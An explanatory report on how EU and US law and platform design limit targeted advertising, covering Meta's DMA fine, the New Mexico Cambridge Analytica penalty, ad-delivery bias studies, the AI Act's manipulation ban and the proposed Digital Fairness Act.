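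The European Commission fined Meta €200 million on 23 April 2025 for breaking the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. It found that Meta's original choice gave users no genuine say over how the company used their data (Euronews, 2026). The fine equalled roughly half a day of Meta's 2024 revenue, while the Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or about $16 billion on that year's revenue.

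Meta is appealing the fine. It argues that the 2023 ruling allowed a paid alternative (Belga News Agency, *Meta appeals €200 million EU fine over data practices*), and that the Commission misread that ruling and ignored the views of data protection authorities (MLex, *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court*, 2025). The court's phrase about a fee gives Meta's argument some support. How strong it is depends on whether a version without adverts is the right equivalent, or whether people should be able to get free access with adverts that use less of their data.

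The European Commission (2025) announced in December that Meta would offer EU users a new choice from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised adverts and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission said it would then ask for evidence on how many people chose each option. Those numbers will be hard to interpret because the screen's design can strongly affect which option people choose. The digital rights group EFF's *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) calls for a ban on charging for privacy and for EU rules that recognise automatic signals from browsers and phones, so that a single refusal would apply to every site.

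### Cambridge Analytica and the $25 billion penalty

Consent also fails if a company loses control of the data after collecting it. Around 2014, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz app on Facebook that could also collect information about their friends. Data on as many as 87 million users reached Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. The firm built psychological profiles of voters to target adverts, including in the 2016 US presidential election (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). A whistleblower made this public in 2018.

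New Mexico sued in 2021 over what Facebook had told people about who could see their data and how it dealt with misinformation and hate speech. On 25 September 2026, a jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading. The jury counted one violation for each person in the state who might have seen each misleading statement, for a total of more than 43 million, according to Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*.

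State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, which would have come to more than $219 billion. In October the judge, Francis Mathew, set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. The judge found that Facebook continued to make public promises after its own staff had concluded it couldn't keep them. The unpaid amount grows by 15% a year, or $3.75 billion.

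Meta plans to appeal, and legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that it has a good chance of reducing the penalty. The weakest point is the count, because the state didn't have to prove that any particular person saw a statement or relied on it. Meta may also argue that the penalty breaks the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The penalty is about $18,000 for each active Facebook user in New Mexico, much more than any plausible loss to those users. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta published its quarterly results a few hours after the ruling and its shares rose by more than 5%.

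New Mexico's case was about misleading statements, so the jury didn't have to decide whether Cambridge Analytica's adverts changed anyone's vote. A company that described its data practices accurately could have used the same profiles without breaking the law the state relied on.

### Bans on sensitive data and on profiling children

The EU's Digital Services Act bans two kinds of targeting outright. Platforms may not use profiling to choose adverts for someone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. They also may not profile anyone for adverts using the categories of data that GDPR treats as sensitive, which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) confirm that the second ban applies even where GDPR would allow the company to process the data. A user's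 consent therefore doesn't lift it. (The EDPB is the board of European data protection regulators.)

In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, after campaigners complained that someone's politics or ethnicity could be inferred from their membership. The EU's highest court had taken a similarly broad view of what counts as sensitive data in 2022, when it ruled that the name of a person's spouse can qualify because it may reveal sexual orientation.

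That reasoning is harder to apply to an ad-serving model. If the model learns from visits to pages about one disease, but nobody labels the visitors as ill, it is unclear whether the platform has used health data. On a broad reading it has, and the platform could not use much of a typical browsing history. A narrower reading would limit the ban to little more than the categories advertisers can choose from a menu.

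Neither reading helps the man with the loan advert. He is an adult, and the list of sensitive data doesn't include being short of money, tired, lonely or recently divorced.

### Why deleting a feature may not be enough

A platform could voluntarily remove any label for people in financial difficulty. Suppose 20% of users are short of money, and 2% of them would accept a loan if they saw it advertised, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. Suppose also that a pattern of late-night activity appears in 60% of the people who are short of money and only 5% of the others. Even without the label, the platform's system could still use this pattern to target the loan advert at people who are short of money.

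Three-quarters of the people with that pattern are then short of money. The model will estimate a 1.55% chance of acceptance for people with the pattern, more than four times the 0.37% for people without it. It still sends the loan advert mostly to people in difficulty, even though it has no information about their finances. Engineers call such a pattern a proxy. Deleting this one might not help either, because a history of several thousand actions can contain many others.

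In 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit with civil rights groups and agreed that adverts for housing, jobs and credit could no longer target people by age, sex or postcode. It also built a new version of its tool for finding people who resemble an advertiser's customers, and left those characteristics out. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested the new tool with customer lists that were mostly men or mostly women. Even though it left out sex, it produced audiences nearly as skewed by sex as those from the old tool.

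The delivery system can also skew an audience when the advertiser doesn't want it to. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Muhammad Ali and colleagues ran their own adverts on Facebook and gave each set the same target audience and budget. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% men and 72% white, while the audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

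To test whether people's clicks had taught Facebook's system who was interested, Ali and colleagues made the pictures in some adverts almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered these adverts to much the same audiences as those with visible pictures, so the system must have been predicting who would respond from the image itself, before anyone had reacted to it.

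Skewed delivery of job adverts could still reflect real differences in who is qualified. In 2021, Basileal Imana and colleagues controlled for this by comparing adverts for jobs that need the same qualifications. One pair was delivery work for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose shoppers are more often women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart one. LinkedIn showed no such skew in comparable tests, so large platforms can apparently avoid it.

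These experiments measured how ad delivery varied by sex and race, which outsiders can study by building audiences from public voter records. No such records exist for people who are tired or in debt. The same delivery mechanism applies to them, but nobody outside the platforms has measured how strongly it favours them.

### Correcting who sees a housing advert

Meta's later system for housing adverts, the Variance Reduction System, adjusts who sees the adverts without changing the model's features. Meta agreed to build it in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, which had accused the company of discriminating in how it delivered these adverts. Meta also paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act.

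Once enough people have seen a housing advert, the system compares them with everyone who was eligible to see it. If half of the eligible people are women but women account for 70% of the showings, the gap is 20 percentage points. The system then raises or lowers the advert's bids in later auctions to narrow the gap. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to the totals so that it can't work out any individual's race from them. The settlement required that by the end of 2023 the gap be no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of the adverts it covered, and by estimated race for 81%.

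*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* tested the system with real adverts. The system reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement counts showings rather than people, so showing an advert five times to one woman helps as much as showing it once to five women. Meta could also have met the targets by showing housing adverts to fewer men without showing them to any more women. A simpler method that the researchers tried reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less, so the higher cost was avoidable.

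A platform could adapt this approach to other groups. To check whether loan adverts go disproportionately to people in financial difficulty, it would need at least a rough estimate of who those people are. Deleting the sensitive information makes that check impossible, so privacy rules that aim to minimise data can conflict with this kind of monitoring.

### When an advert counts as illegal manipulation

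Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, directly bans some manipulation. It contains two relevant prohibitions, and a system violates one only if it meets all of that prohibition's conditions.

| | Manipulative techniques | Exploiting vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
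| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, and leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts it |
| Harm | Significant, or reasonably likely to be | Significant, or reasonably likely to be |

Either ban can apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so nobody has to prove that an engineer of an ad-serving model wanted to mislead anyone.

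Ordinary advertising mostly falls outside Article 5 because it doesn't meet the other thresholds. Regretting a small purchase isn't significant harm, and matching an advert to someone's interests isn't in itself deceptive or subliminal. The Act's preamble adds that common and legitimate advertising practices are not harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws.

The loan advert comes closer than most. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission gives the example of an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in severe financial difficulty. The man's loan might qualify if its terms were bad enough, but not if he was only tired, because tiredness is neither an economic situation nor a disability.

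A regulator would also struggle to prove the effect on behaviour. Most people who buy or sign up after seeing an advert would have done so anyway, so the platform could argue that this man would have borrowed without it. A randomised test could show that the timing caused extra loans across a large group, but usually only the platform can run such a test. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

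Existing consumer law has a lower threshold because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Zardiashvili argues that adverts tailored to exploit a person's vulnerabilities can count as aggressive. The law is hard to enforce because enforcement relies heavily on complaints, and people don't complain about influence they haven't noticed.

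Courts have also tended to assume the average consumer is well informed and careful. The EU's highest court softened this assumption in November 2024, when it accepted that biases can affect an average consumer's decisions. Johann Laux, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter think judges could go further without any new law. They suggest stricter scrutiny when a dominant company does the targeting, according to the University of Oxford's *Profiling by powerful tech firms risks undermining consumer choice*. One of their examples is an advert offering an overpriced investment to people who seem to be in an extroverted mood, since researchers have linked extroversion with paying too much for shares.

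### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the directive. The explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) traces the proposal to a mandate to tackle several practices, including online profiling that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal itself does much less about adverts.

Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban all traders from using profiling to target adverts at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, and from targeting adverts at anyone through profiling based on sensitive data. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, had recommended the ban on targeting minors in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026). Platforms already face both bans under the Digital Services Act, so the article exempts them, and Instagram's adverts would hardly change. *The Digital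 Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities. The Commission left this ban out of the article.

The proposal also narrows the idea of a vulnerable consumer in one respect. Besides age, disability and credulity, it would count a misfortune or circumstance only if it is grave enough to impair the person's judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that money worries, exhaustion and loneliness come and go, and that companies can detect them from behaviour. By that reasoning the man's sleepless night matters, but the proposed wording probably wouldn't cover it.

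Other parts of the proposal are stronger. It would ban interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, and it blacklists ten practices, such as fake notifications. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The proposal would also require an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered having these features off by default but decided against it, partly because of the disruption to businesses. Domínguez de Olazábal expects people to click through confusing settings until they give up, as they do with cookie banners.

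The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year (about €30 for each person in the EU), including wasted time. Only a small part of this can come from the rules on adverts.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal should do more. The German journalist Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("a missed chance"), calls it patchwork that leaves people unprotected against tracking and the trade in their data. Before the proposal came out, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with corporate members, argued in *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) that special rules for vulnerable groups are redundant and bad for privacy. The privacy objection has some merit, since a company can't treat vulnerable people differently without working out who they are. But platforms already collect the behavioural data that reveals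 this, and a rule could allow them to use what they infer about vulnerability only for protection.

Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position yet. If they adopt the Act, it will apply a year after it enters into force.

### Changing what the system maximises

A platform could also keep its data and features and change the ranking rule, so that it subtracts something for purchases people regret:

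**total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score − λ × estimated chance of a regretted purchase**

Here λ is the penalty in dollars. In the earlier example, buyers regretted Product A far more often than Product B, but B won only if λ was above $5.41. With no penalty, A wins and pays $0.30 per showing, just enough to beat B. With λ at $6, B wins and pays about $0.29, and the platform loses less than 4% of its revenue from that showing. With λ at $10, B pays only $0.215 and the platform loses 28%. A modest penalty can therefore change which product people see at little cost to the platform, at least when the two adverts are close in the auction.

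The platform would have to find out which purchases people regret. It could ask a sample of buyers a month later and train a second model to predict the answers for everyone else. YouTube has done something similar with videos. In 2021 it said that it asked viewers to rate videos they had watched, counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as valuable, and trained a model to predict ratings for viewers it hadn't asked.

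Since 2018, Meta has collected ratings of its advertisers by asking people about things they bought through Facebook adverts. Sellers with poor scores pay more to reach the same number of people, and Meta can ban the worst. This policy is close to the rule above, but Meta scores each seller as a whole. A seller whose customers often regret what they buy at one in the morning could still get a good average score if its daytime customers are happy. Meta hasn't published what the policy costs or how much regret it prevents.

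Small sellers would have reason to worry about a stricter version. Suppose 5% of a sock company's customers regret their purchase, but the platform has only ten survey answers. There is a 9% chance that two or more of the ten are unhappy, which would make the company's regret rate appear to be at least 20%. Refunds and complaints are easier to count than survey answers, but sellers can lower the refund count by making refunds difficult, and competitors can file false complaints.

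Google has published the most about the effects of pursuing a longer-term objective. Henning Hohnhold and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who saw many poor adverts on Google's search pages learned to ignore adverts in general. They measured this by keeping random groups of users on different settings for months. An extra advert raised revenue at first, then lowered it as people clicked less. Google used the results to halve the number of adverts on mobile searches, and expected to gain revenue in the long run. The company's interests coincided with its users' in this case because annoyed people stop clicking, but someone who regrets taking out an advertised loan may keep clicking on adverts for years.

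Withholding personalised adverts from a group of users for a long period would show what personalisation does over time. Facebook already has a group that sees no adverts in the main feed, but that group can't be used to measure the effect of personalisation. In the nearest test, Tianshu Sun and colleagues stopped personal data from being used in home-page recommendations for a random group of customers at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company. Clicks and purchases from the recommendations fell sharply. The experiment was short, though, and measured activity on the site, not whether people were happier with what they bought.

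Such a group need not be expensive. If adverts without personal data earned half as much as personalised ones, showing only those adverts to 0.1% of Meta's users (about 3.6 million people) would cost the company roughly $32 million a quarter, or 0.05% of its advertising revenue.

### Outside checks

For the most part, only the platform can see whether any of these limits works. The Digital Services Act is meant to change this. All platforms must label adverts and disclose how they were targeted, and the largest must also keep a public archive of them, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The largest platforms must also carry out a yearly assessment of the risks they create, pay for an independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data.

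The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the Act has not made clear whether platforms' measures against harmful adverts are effective. In its preliminary findings on scam adverts in December 2026, the Commission said that the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, and that Meta apparently hadn't learned from them.

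Researchers can do useful audits without the platform's help, as Ali and colleagues did by buying adverts like any other customer, but they can see only the totals that advertisers see. A group at New York University instead asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in 2021, saying the extension collected data without permission.

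To test the loan advert, an auditor would need the platform to provide the hour of each showing, a record of who took out the loan, and permission to survey the borrowers. An archive of adverts provides none of these, and the advert itself is unremarkable.

### The cost to small advertisers and free services

According to DIGIT, Meta says the less personalised adverts that the EU requires lead to "poorer outcomes for users, advertisers and platforms". The claim about advertisers is well supported. Wernerfelt and colleagues estimate that losing outside data would raise the typical cost of an extra customer from about $38 to $50, and that small businesses would lose most. A company that makes $45 from each new customer, before advertising costs, would go from earning $7 on each one to losing $5, so it might stop advertising.

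Estimates of how much revenue websites would lose without behavioural targeting vary widely. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that American users who had opted out of it brought in 52% less advertising revenue than similar users who hadn't. The UK's competition regulator analysed an experiment by Google and estimated that publishers lost about 70% of their revenue when Google couldn't use cookies to personalise adverts. Veronica Marotta and colleagues found that a cookie raised revenue by about 4% at a large American media company.

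The high figures probably overstate the effect of a rule that applies to everyone. When advertisers can track only some visitors, they shift their spending towards those visitors. If they could track nobody, they would still have to spend much of that money somewhere. The Dutch public broadcaster dropped tracking cookies in 2020 and its online advertising revenue rose over the following months, though it also stopped using some of the companies that had taken a share of that revenue.

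A complete ban on personal data would be serious even for Meta. Excluding the charge for the settlement over teenagers, its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $22.9 billion, according to Gerut. If it had lost half of its advertising revenue and its costs had stayed the same, it would have made a loss of nearly $9 billion. But neither European nor American rules are close to a complete ban, and Meta could reduce its heavy spending on AI.

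Limits on outside data can also strengthen the largest platforms, because they have plenty of their own. France's competition regulator fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for how it introduced its tracking prompt. The regulator accepted the aim of protecting privacy, but found that the design was needlessly burdensome and hurt small publishers most, because they depend on other companies' data to sell their adverts.
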